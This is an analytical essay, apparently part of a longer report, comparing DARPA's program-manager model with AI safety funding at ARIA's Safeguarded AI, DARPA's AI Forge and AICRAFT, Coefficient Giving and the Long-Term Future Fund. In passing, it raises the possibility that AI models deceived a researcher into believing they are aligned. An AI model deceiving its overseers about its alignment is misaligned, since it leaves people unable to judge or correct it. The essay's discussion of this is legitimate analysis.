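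The investigators concluded that Dugan had broken a rule against endorsing a company, even by implication, but they did not substantiate the other allegations. DARPA awarded RedXDefense $1.75 million in contracts while she was director, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Pentagon Geek Caught in Shady Deal*. The investigators found no evidence that she had asked anyone to consider the company or that her briefings had brought it new revenue.

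Dugan replied that she had asked for ethics advice, followed it exactly and never explicitly endorsed the company. The investigators answered that she had not told the adviser she would be using the company's sales material. She was in a difficult position, because she was an expert on finding explosives and had developed her main idea about how to do it at RedXDefense. To avoid promoting the company at all, she might have had to keep some of her best advice to herself. But she could have removed the company's slogan and copyrighted charts.

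Gabriel's role illustrates a more general problem, which is that a subordinate is not an independent replacement for a boss with a conflict of interest. After a trip to Afghanistan in 2010, Dugan made it a priority to use bomb-detecting dogs better. RedXDefense had already worked on this for DARPA, and Gabriel directed that it get a chance to compete for the new work. The investigators found no evidence that Dugan had told him to do so, but he was deciding about a company that his boss had founded.

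The investigation also came too late to change much. Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014) reports that Dugan had left for Google in 2012 and that the Pentagon released its report in August 2014, fifteen months after finishing it. An AI safety foundation could copy DARPA's practice of naming a replacement for a grantmaker with a conflict of interest. It would need a second person who understands the subject and doesn't work for the grantmaker, which may be difficult with only a few staff.

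## Program directors in AI safety at ARIA, and DARPA's own AI safety funding

In AI safety, the job closest to a DARPA program manager's is at ARIA, the British agency modeled on DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI program runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 with a budget of £59 million, or about £17 million a year, roughly half of DARPA's crude average per manager. David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as "davidad," designed the program and led it until spring 2026. By then he had canceled the most expensive part of his plan and stopped believing in the international agreement it was meant to bring about.

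### What an ARIA director can do

ARIA usually appoints its Programme Directors for three years and can extend that by two, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). The next group of directors will start in May 2027. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, ran HACMS, DARPA's program on hack-resistant drones. She says a time limit "forces you to be decisive."

The government left the choice of research to ARIA's leadership rather than to ministers, according to techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA*. A program director works within a broad area that ARIA calls an "opportunity space" and writes a thesis for a program. The thesis has to describe a capability that would change what people think is possible, could bring very large benefits, and probably won't exist unless ARIA pays for it.

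Dalrymple published his thesis in February 2024 and asked the public to criticize it. Some readers worried that nobody would find a use for the tools, so he started looking for applications earlier than planned. Asking for criticism this way takes little effort and brings in outside advice without giving outsiders a vote. Like DARPA's managers, he had wide freedom but did not act alone. When he later wanted to make a much bigger change, he first discussed it with ARIA's chief technology officer and chief executive.

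### The first plan

AI companies check their systems mostly by asking a model many questions, counting the unsafe answers, and paying skilled people to try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that passing these tests gives little confidence, because users will try things the testers never thought of. He wanted a guarantee that would cover every plausible situation.

Suppose an AI system will balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, human experts and AI would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about. They would then specify what counts as safe in the model's terms, such as a chance of a major blackout below 0.1% a year. Another AI would search for a proof that the system meets the specification if the model is right. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to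 trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper."

The model is the hardest part to trust. If it leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof offers no protection against that failure. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz tells Dalrymple that the method seems to move his uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple answers that the model doesn't have to predict everything. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a good model might still support a proof that three simultaneous hurricanes are less than 1% likely.

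That is a reasonable answer for a power grid, because engineers understand the physics. It is less convincing for an AI that advises people, because nobody has an equally good theory of how people respond. Dalrymple accepts that the method has limits, and estimates that its strictest version, in which a problem has exactly one correct answer, could cover tasks worth 5–12% of the economy.

He divided the program into three parts. The first would build the language for writing models and checking proofs. The second was a single large machine learning project to develop AI that could do the modeling and proving, and to train systems simple enough to verify. The third would apply the results to electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar problems. Each part was meant to refute a different skeptical belief: that nobody can define real-world safety mathematically, that a provably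 safe system couldn't compete with an ordinary one, and that nobody would use a provably safe system even if it were competitive.

Dalrymple also hoped the program would change how governments and companies behaved. He guessed that they expected provably safe AI to take 30 years of research and, in the meantime, to earn only 3% of what unrestricted AI could. Few would wait on those terms. His game theory model suggested that if a successful program changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, each could rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, provided the others did too. The numbers are guesses, but the model shows that much of the plan's value depended on international cooperation.

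### Stopping the machine learning project

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, nearly a third of the budget. By November 2025, when applications for the main project were about to close, Dalrymple had concluded that he would probably reject all of them. The last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon do most of what the project was meant to develop.

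In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he then mentioned his doubts to the chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could. They called the chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it."

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modeling and proof. It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The teams building tools kept their contracts and objectives. Teams in the first round of applications could finish their projects, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

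This was gentler than the DARPA practice that MIT professors disliked, in which a student could lose funding in the middle of a thesis. It mostly hurt people who had not yet won any money. Applicants for the machine learning project may have spent weeks on proposals that nobody would fund, and the first-round teams lost their obvious next source of support.

At DARPA, Joshua Elliott kept funding an older kind of language software until large language models overtook it. Dalrymple saw a similar change coming and stopped before most of the money was spent, which looks like a good decision given Elliott's experience.

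Some evidence supports his forecast. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of about 12,500 tasks in which off-the-shelf models had to write programs, with proofs, from a specification alone. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But the benchmark provided the specifications. It did not test whether AI could supply the sound model and good definition of safety that people would still need for a power grid.

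### Nora Ammann's program

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA says it designs programs to outlive their founders and describes the change as a source of fresh leadership, though Ammann had helped run this program from the start. That probably made the handover easier, because she already knew the researchers and the reasons for the earlier choices. A DARPA manager, by contrast, can inherit a program from a stranger and never have believed in it.

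Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, starts from a different problem: AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it. She wants to build open-source tools that let large numbers of agents write, store and check proofs together, while people focus on whether the specifications are right. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program therefore aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, beginning with cybersecurity.

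The program may have turned to cybersecurity to suit ARIA's new chief executive, Fisher, whose HACMS program used mathematical proofs to protect vehicles from hackers. Dalrymple was already proposing a mathematically verified firewall in November 2025, before Fisher took over, but he knew she was coming and cited HACMS as a precedent. He also had good independent reasons to choose cybersecurity, since AI was making cyberattacks easier and researchers can test a piece of software much sooner than they can test a power grid.

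In May, ARIA offered £20 million for the new work. It planned to pay three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build secure software components and prove that they were secure. Another team would get £2–3 million to attack them. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks, the teams build a component and prove things about it.
- For one week, the attackers try to break it.
- In the last week, the teams study the attackers' report and agree on a new target with ARIA's staff.

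ARIA planned to start the projects on September 1, 2026, so the first cycle would have ended in late October. The schedule resembles the monthly robot tests that Larry Jackel ran at DARPA. With only six weeks, a team might choose an easy target, though ARIA has to approve each one. Paying an independent team to find mistakes is a clear improvement on DARPA's hafnium program, which paid mostly people associated with the original experiment.

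The program has produced mostly theory so far, as Dalrymple acknowledged after the handover. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a document of hundreds of pages setting out the mathematics for large models of the world was due in September. Programmers had started on Kolm, a database in which many AIs could build and check proofs together, but it was at a very early stage. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, as originally planned.

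One of the application teams, led by the startup HASH, is further along. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is now testing its ideas with companies. This is reasonable progress after two years of long-term research. Dalrymple has already left the job, but it is too early to tell whether he chose the right projects.

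### Fast correction or one person's change of mind?

ARIA presents the change of direction as a success for its way of working. The best argument for this view is ARIA's own rule that it should fund things that would not otherwise happen. If AI companies were about to build the missing capabilities anyway, another £18 million would have achieved little. A review panel asked to rank the applications would probably have picked the best one and might never have considered whether the project still made sense. A director with the authority to cancel the project could ask that question at any time.

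By the same rule, however, cybersecurity is a less obvious choice. Cyberattacks cost the world trillions of pounds a year by ARIA's estimate, so companies and governments already have strong reasons to pay to prevent them. ARIA answers that most of them fix flaws one at a time, while a proof can eliminate a whole class of flaws. This is a good answer as long as proofs remain expensive, but if commercial AI makes them cheap within a year or two, the argument that ended the machine learning project could also apply to some of ARIA's tools. Ammann seems aware of this, since she calls the program a set of bets about a moving target and plans to keep revising its goals.

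A drawback of this discretion is that a few people's forecasts changed the prospects of a small field. In 2024 Dalrymple wrote that very little research was aimed at quantitative safety guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. Researchers who wanted to prove things about power grids probably had few other funders of ARIA's size. By ARIA's account, the four people who discussed stopping the machine learning project all worked on the program or ran the agency. Anyone who disagreed with the decision had little chance to argue against it, though it may have been right.

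Dalrymple's views on AI were also changing in ways that ARIA's account doesn't mention. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if researchers make no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. He has since put it below 5%. His estimate fell partly because he expects many AI systems to turn out well-meaning. He now hopes these systems will use tools like Safeguarded AI's to prove things to one another and defend people against dangerous AI.

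Dalrymple bases this mostly on his own long conversations with models, and admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes both possible explanations as striking: either Dalrymple is right and the technical problem of alignment is basically solved, or the models have fooled a researcher who used to think this sort of alignment was extremely difficult.

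Several researchers have also become more hopeful about parts of the problem, but they don't go nearly as far. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, expects many current methods to fail once models are superhuman.

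Dalrymple has changed his mind before. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written dialogue, he recalls writing in some of his first online comments on the subject, 14 years earlier, that he was not worried about AI. By 2022, according to the podcast's introduction, he put the chance of disaster above 70%. Changing one's mind is often a good sign in a researcher, but if a program's direction followed every such change, the people it funded could never plan more than a year ahead.

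Dalrymple's optimism does not seem to have driven the decisions here. ARIA said it stopped the machine learning project because of AI's rapid progress, a reason that applies whether or not the models are aligned. Ammann's thesis doesn't rely on his optimism either. It assumes that AI can help with proofs without being trusted blindly, and treats the future reliability of alignment methods as an open question. Verified software will be more useful if AI turns out to be less trustworthy than Dalrymple thinks.

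Dalrymple's view of international politics probably affected the program more. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that countries would agree on safe ways to use AI. He dropped that assumption partly because of reports that China was trying to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which he thinks leaves its leaders with little reason to slow down. Ammann also thinks agreement has become less likely. But this is a forecast about diplomacy, and ARIA hired Dalrymple, a software engineer, to develop mathematical tools. An AI safety funder that gives technical experts this much authority should expect them to make political judgments too, and might want someone with different expertise to question those judgments.

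### AI Forge

DARPA's largest recent effort in this area, AI Forge, gives much less power to one person. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it, working closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models. On June 1, 2026, DARPA published the program's research challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. The program funds university research on how to understand what AI systems are doing, keep them under human control, and make them withstand deliberate attacks.

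All three are standard subjects in AI safety, although the purpose here is military. DARPA (2026) wants AI that works in life-or-death situations and at speeds too fast for ordinary human oversight. It argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This resembles one of the conditions under which Azoulay and colleagues expect the DARPA model to work.

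A DARPA program manager usually chooses the program's goal. For AI Forge, DARPA instead brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to reach a consensus. They settled on 15 research challenges, which the program will reconsider every six months, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026).

A council also chooses the projects. *About AI Forge*, on GovSignals' application website, describes the steps. A university sends a five-page summary to Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the program. Riverside passes it to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to present in person and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts, and each winning team gets 12 months for its project.

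AI Forge has a DARPA program manager, Matthew Marge. In June he told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round's limit was $1.5 million per project, less than the average ARPA-E award, though this excluded computing costs. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses from universities. The first round has closed, but the website listed no active projects in late August 2026, so there are no results to judge.

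DARPA has a practical reason for sharing control. Universities need the companies' models and computing power, and DARPA wants the military agencies to use the results, so all of them expect a say. DARPA may not think that a council picks better research. Sharing control is still an odd fit with its stated reluctance to let committees approve new programs.

The application rules could also screen out unusual ideas before the council sees them. Each university may submit only one summary per round, on one challenge. If it sends several, only the first valid one counts. A university with many good laboratories, such as MIT or Berkeley, must therefore choose one idea, and its administrators may prefer a conventional proposal from a well-known professor. Nonprofit research groups, which do a lot of AI safety work, can't lead a project.

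Sharing decisions among agencies also doesn't necessarily protect those decisions from political pressure. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If other agencies on the program answer to the same White House, adding them increases the program's independence by less than their number suggests.

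### AICRAFT and the objection to military money

DARPA has also paid for a much smaller experiment, a seedling called AICRAFT. AE Studio, a company, runs it on the theory that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to try them. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and lend each a team of engineers for two weeks.

The researcher would receive $1,000 and spend about two hours a week directing the engineers, who would do at least 60 hours of work. Applicants had to write only 500 words about their idea and what two weeks of work might reveal. Applications closed in March 2026, and AE Studio expected to announce its choices by late April. It could then recommend the most promising work to DARPA for another three months of support.

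AE Studio's staff judge the applications, so DARPA has handed most of the discretion to a contractor. They said they particularly wanted ideas that no other funder or employer would support. This is closer to the champions rule than anything in AI Forge, and a bad choice wastes little because each test lasts only two weeks. However, that is only long enough for ideas that can show some sign of success quickly. A researcher with a slow idea would still need another funder, and a failed test might unfairly put that funder off.

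Some people in AI safety don't want the military to pay for this research. One opponent of AICRAFT argued that armed forces are the worst possible users of powerful AI, because they want some of their AI to be dangerous. On this view, making an AI reliably obey a military doesn't count as progress on safety.

Supporters reply that AICRAFT pays for basic research, the same category as National Science Foundation grants. They also argue that the military will build AI with or without safety researchers' help, and that it will be harder to control without it. An army has good reason to want this help, since it can't safely use a weapon that might pursue hidden goals.

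Better research might change how much the military uses AI, though the second argument assumes it won't. If commanders are holding back because current systems are unreliable, making the systems more reliable will lead to more of them in the field. The research could still be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophic accident, but a researcher should consider both the added use and the accidents prevented. The "basic research" label describes how early the work is, so it doesn't help much in predicting what people will eventually do with it.

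AI Forge's publication rules are a better answer to the objection. The program expects universities to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so civilian laboratories and researchers in other countries can use a new method for detecting deception as easily as the Pentagon can. The same licenses let anyone adapt the work for weapons, but an objection on that ground would apply to most openly published safety research, whoever pays for it.

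## How much AI safety foundation staff decide alone

Coefficient Giving planned to give AI safety more than $1 billion in 2026, so its staff have far more influence over the field than ARIA's do. In March 2026 a former Coefficient grantmaker roughly guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were choosing AI safety grants. If they shared $1 billion equally, each would direct $17–33 million a year, somewhat less than the crude average for a DARPA program manager.

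On paper, Coefficient believes in individual judgment at least as strongly as DARPA does. In practice, its staff usually need permission.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky wrote "Hits-based Giving" in 2016, when he ran the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy. The article starts from expected value, which is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. By this standard, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and a funder should not mind that the riskier grant will probably achieve nothing.

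Karnofsky then gave three reasons to expect that the best grants will often be long shots. First, philanthropy has had successes so large that a single one could make up for a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the birth control pill. Second, foundations don't have to please voters or make a profit, so they can support ideas that governments and companies can't. Third, venture capitalists face a similar problem, and many of them rely on a few enormous successes.

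If a few hits do most of the good, a funder should drop any rule that would have excluded them. Karnofsky thought that requiring strong evidence or expert agreement would exclude hits, because an idea with both has probably found funding already. He thought requiring many people to agree would exclude them too, because a compromise between people with different views will probably be sensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wanted the grants for each cause to depend largely on "the single person who is most informed about the cause," who would look for outstanding people and fund them with few or no conditions.

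The historical part of this argument is open to selection bias because it relies on success stories. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that any list of the most prominent philanthropists of the time would have included these donors anyway. That helps only a little, because these donors could still have made many grants that failed.

The case against requiring consensus is also a weak argument for letting one person decide. A foundation could instead let any one of several people approve a grant, as venture capital firms do under the champions rule. Under Karnofsky's ideal, an applicant who fails to convince the best-informed person has nobody else at the foundation to try.

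A year later, Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared three ways for a donor to delegate:

| Approach | How it works | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Staff find projects, and the donor judges each one | Staff propose what is easy to justify, not what they think is best |
| People | The donor picks staff and defers to them | The donor picks badly, or staff favor people they know |
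| Processes | Reviewers score proposals against fixed criteria | Applicants learn to game the criteria, and unusual ideas lose |

He preferred to delegate to people when looking for big successes, and thought fixed processes suited government agencies that need to avoid looking unfair. But he admitted that delegating depends on choosing the right people, and that the only good way he knew to evaluate someone was to work with them for a long time. DARPA's recruiters have the same difficulty evaluating candidates.

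### Who mentions DARPA

The main public accounts of how AI safety foundations work rarely compare their grantmakers explicitly to DARPA's program managers. Neither of Karnofsky's essays mentions DARPA, nor does Coefficient's current account of its approach, and 80,000 Hours mentions the agency only as a useful place to have worked. The clearest appeals to DARPA's example in AI safety come from ARIA. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay on LessWrong, draws instead on the example of Vannevar Bush, who organized American military research during the Second World War.

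Comparisons with venture capital are much more common. Karnofsky cited an essay by the startup investor Paul Graham. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of his 2016 article, keeps the analogy, and 80,000 Hours also uses it. The Transformative AI Fund, announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), expects most of its grants to return little and "the occasional home run" to make up for the rest. Its head used to work in venture capital.

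Comparing grantmakers to venture capitalists leads to different advice than comparing them to DARPA program managers. A venture capitalist usually backs a founder's own plan, while a DARPA program manager writes the plan and hires people to carry it out. Karnofsky's preference for funding strong leaders with few conditions is much closer to venture capital, and leaves out the program design and active management that DARPA combines with discretion.

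Grantmakers' habits have since moved somewhat toward DARPA's. Coefficient issued a $40 million call for technical safety research that described the topics it wanted to fund. One of its technical grantmakers says they spend most of their time trying to get better proposals, by writing such calls and pitching ideas to researchers. When Julian Hazell worked at Coefficient, he thought the field needed more training in practical policy work, so he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship. The institute had already considered one, and Hazell's advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. This looks a lot like starting a small DARPA program, though without the technical milestones.

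### Getting a grant approved at Coefficient

In 2016 and 2017, every grant needed approval from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who co-founded Good Ventures, the foundation's main source of money. They hoped to scrutinize each program officer less as they came to trust that person's judgment. To keep some check on officers in the meantime, they experimented with what Karnofsky called the "50/40/10" rule:

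- For at least 50% of an officer's portfolio, the approvers wanted to understand the grants fairly well and be excited about them.
- For another 40%, they only needed to see how the grants might look exciting to someone who knew more.
- For the last 10%, they would defer completely, even if they couldn't see the case at all, as long as the grants were unlikely to do much harm.

For an officer with a $30 million portfolio, this would have allowed $3 million in grants that the approvers saw no reason to make.

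The rule may no longer apply, since Coefficient Giving's updated article doesn't mention it and describes a looser arrangement. Senior leaders still formally approve grants, but they often defer to the staff who know the subject best. Experienced staff can approve some grants themselves when the potential benefit is high and time is short, and one grant took three days from proposal to approval. However, Coefficient now says it will not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, a restriction that wasn't in Karnofsky's version.

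DARPA's main check comes once, when its director approves a program. The manager can then spend tens of millions of dollars on it with fairly light supervision. A Coefficient officer formally needs approval for each grant. If the average grant were $500,000, an officer would need 60 approvals to move $30 million. That could be much more restrictive than DARPA's system, or it could be a formality, depending on how often Coefficient's leaders reject a recommendation. Neither Karnofsky nor the updated article gives that rate.

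The donors can also overrule everyone. Good Ventures has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient's staff used to work on. At other foundations, the grantmaker may have to persuade the donor directly, and 80,000 Hours warns that donors tend to know less about the field and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. Karnofsky described the same problem with judging projects.

Karnofsky wrote that the foundation usually gave money without conditions, in case a grantee's plans changed. An officer therefore has less control after the award than a DARPA manager does. Some grantmakers have still helped by finding board members or a co-founder for a grantee, and one arranged media training for a researcher whom journalists had started to call.

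None of these accounts mentions a term limit for staff. Hazell left Coefficient for another AI safety foundation after two and a half years, a short stay even by DARPA's standards. DARPA managers, by contrast, usually stop giving out money when they leave. If AI safety grantmakers mostly move between funders, the field gets new ideas about grantmaking more slowly than its staff turnover suggests.

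Coefficient's staff estimate the odds that a grant will succeed and later check those forecasts, a practice DARPA could copy. Adam Russell recommended something similar for the ARPA agencies. Checking forecasts also lets a foundation judge its grantmakers before any of them has funded a major success.

It may need one, because hits in AI safety are hard to identify. The three successes that Coefficient describes in its updated article are in protein design, housing policy and farm animal welfare. For AI safety, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has pointed to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project. Its first class had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. These figures show how many people entered the field, but they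 don't measure whether AI became safer.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to new and speculative projects, and in its later years it funded mostly AI safety. Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. An average DARPA program manager directs more than that total in a single year.

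One of the fund's managers investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average reached a threshold, which was at first between 2.0 and 2.5, and later 2.9. If the investigator gave a proposal 5 and two colleagues each gave it 1, the average of 2.3 would fall short of the later threshold. The fund best known for speculative grants therefore used the method most likely to filter out disputed ones, at least when several managers voted.

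The managers still made some unusual choices. One recommended $220,000 for a year of work by a researcher whose research directions he had found unpromising, because the researcher kept producing more interesting results than he expected. A panel scoring the written proposal might have missed this, since the best evidence was that the manager had repeatedly underestimated the researcher.

Most of the LTFF's managers worked part-time and spent the rest of their week on research, policy or running organizations. The fund's outgoing head defends this choice in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), arguing that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work to develop deep views of their own. DARPA addresses the same problem by employing its managers full-time but only for a few years. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will have full-time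 staff, which should make it faster, but it will have to find another way to keep them in touch with the research.

The outgoing head gives two more reasons for closing. The LTFF belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and the grants its head found most exciting often created legal or reputational risks for the charity, such as grants to individuals and companies or for work close to politics. Over time, the head became less willing to consider grants that would be hard for the charity to handle. DARPA's legal exemptions spare it some of this trouble. Foundation staff who are told to be bold will still hesitate if every bold grant requires weeks of legal review.

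The other reason was that the fund's head thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team should not inherit the reputation attached to its name. DARPA keeps its name and reputation although its program managers keep changing. Either DARPA has something that outlasts its managers, such as its procedures and long-serving contractors, or its current managers get credit for work they had nothing to do with, and probably both are true.

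### Friends as applicants

Karnofsky was unusually frank about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy hired people with strong connections in their fields, so program officers were often friends with the best applicants. Karnofsky himself lived with friends who shared his interest in effective philanthropy, and he did not want to exclude their advice or projects. He argued that if a few grants do most of the good, a rule against funding friends might exclude the best grant.

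His safeguards were to tell the decision-makers about any relationship, look for the best arguments against a grant, and ask colleagues without such ties for their opinion. DARPA's rules are stricter, because disclosing a tie to a recent employer generally isn't enough to let a manager take part in the decision. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organizations it funded, so outsiders could no longer check how well its safeguards worked.

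In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in a deal that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. OpenAI later made his then-fiancée and her sibling vice presidents. A commenter in *Questions about OP grant to Helena* (2023), a forum discussion of a different grant, had no doubt that Karnofsky sincerely thought the OpenAI grant would do good, but objected that nobody's judgment is reliable on such an uncertain question when people close to them may benefit. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationships in its write-up and justified the grant as a way to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. People still disagree about whether the grant reduced the danger from powerful AI or sped up the race to build it, so we can't tell from the result whether the relationships distorted the decision.

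The LTFF had a smaller version of this problem when it closed. It planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, about $2.8 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by one of its own managers, Oliver Habryka. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees, which would have been up to $140,000. A commenter welcomed this but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many grantees will be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers.

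### When the largest funder says no

Coefficient probably provided well over half of all AI safety philanthropy through 2024. If each funder overlooks 40% of good projects, three funders who judge independently would all reject only about 6% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). An applicant whom Coefficient rejects therefore needs other funders that have their own money and make their own decisions.

AI safety grant programs often share funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, though the LTFF then tried to become more independent. The research group FAR.AI funds its own grant program from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, and only researchers whom experts nominate can apply, according to *Grantmaking*, its page for applicants. The first round of Lightcone Commons, which expects to give out $15–25 million, has several funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose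 fortune is also behind Good Ventures. These programs still give applicants another person to convince, which has some value even if the money comes from the same source.

Funders also influence one another's opinions. Karnofsky advised hesitating over a project that seemed to suit another funder, because that funder might have turned it down for a good reason. The advice is sensible for one foundation among many, but if every small AI safety funder follows it, one mistaken rejection by Coefficient can deter all the others. A person who advised a different fund on a policy group's application admitted to "mainly deferring" to people in Washington.

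Coefficient Giving accepts that it and Good Ventures hold a "concentrated share" of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to recognize that technical safety research was becoming more valuable as AI improved. For a time after November 2022, only one person there focused mainly on funding that research. The foundation has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts so that its grantees depend on it less.

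Another of Coefficient's remedies is to fund experts who disagree with it and with one another, Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Two groups it had funded reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models help people make biological weapons. It also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. This is a strength, and few funders do it. But Coefficient still chooses which critics to fund, so the practice helps more with mistakes it already suspects than with ones it can't see.

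DARPA has much less power over its applicants than Coefficient does, because a researcher DARPA turns down can try the NSF, the armed services' research offices or a company. A mistake by one DARPA manager therefore does less harm than the same mistake by Coefficient's only specialist in a subject.

### Do the grantmakers know enough?

In 2025 a critic who heads a Washington advocacy group looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund). None seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. One had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, and a few others had worked at nonprofits. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but not to work on AI. The critic also counted about four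 people with research backgrounds for every one with experience in political advocacy.

The critic had a stake in this, since several of these funders had rejected the group's applications and the group had run out of money. But the census relied on public profiles, and the critic sent a draft to all five funders before publishing it. Some offered corrections, but the critic said none of them affected the main finding.

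DARPA often hires scientists who have no grantmaking experience, so by its standards the lack of it is not a serious fault. The shortage of political experience is more worrying, because a former researcher may not be the right person to judge a plan for lobbying Congress.

The critic wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics, as many government programs do. The critic had worked on homelessness programs in which a housing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Open Philanthropy's rejection letter to the advocacy group cited doubts about its "political aptitudes" but gave no scores, so the group couldn't tell how far short it had fallen.

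Funders had several answers. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but weighs them as a whole. One grantmaker feared that a group scored on the number of its meetings with Congress would schedule hundreds of useless ones. A Long-Term Future Fund manager had once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but concluded that such estimates were too difficult to get right. Another doubted that any well-functioning fund used formal criteria, and the critic replied with a list of foundations that do.

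The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the critic would let a grantmaker overrule the scores after writing down why. Written scores would not make AI safety grantmaking bureaucratic if staff overruled them as readily as ARPA-E's program directors do. The scores would also leave a record that someone could later compare with the results.

Hiring more experts would help too, but funders say they can't find them. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one reader complained that funders advertise a desperate shortage but then want people with six or more years of experience. Hazell had explained that Coefficient gets plenty of bright young applicants but few senior ones who can manage a team. Foundations are also cautious because a busy manager can't check a grant as easily as a research report. DARPA limits this risk with short first contracts.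 A foundation could do the same if, as Karnofsky believed, it can only evaluate people by working with them.

### Who should decide what the field needs?

Another proposal, from someone developing a training course for AI safety grantmakers, is to split up the job. At present an applicant usually has to notice a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and show that they are the right person to run it. The grantmaker judges all three at once, so people with a good idea but poor management skills get turned down, as do good managers without an idea. Under the proposal, specialists in "field strategy" would find the gaps and design the projects, and grantmakers would only have to judge who could carry them out.

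The think tank IFP already works partly this way. It pays $10,000 for a project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps find someone to lead the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ field strategists full-time.

Having strategists design projects and separate grantmakers choose who leads them would bring AI safety closer to DARPA, although at DARPA one person usually does both. With the roles split, the grantmaker may not understand why a project matters. When the leader wants to change direction, it will be unclear whether the strategist or the grantmaker should decide.

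Grantmakers reply that they already do this work. 80,000 Hours describes some who think of a project first and then look for a founder. *Industrializing a small field* argues that they don't do it enough. Its example is a well-known framework in cryptography for dealing with people who would cheat only if they wouldn't get caught. Researchers who study how to verify what AI developers are doing have adopted the framework, but the essay found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered money to the scientists who invented it.

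The Transformative AI Fund takes the opposite approach. It accepts applications from anyone at any time, and it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to ask for. Abraham Karem's drone, which a DARPA manager turned down and the director rescued, is a good argument for setting aside some money for ideas that fit nobody's strategy.

### The Helena grant

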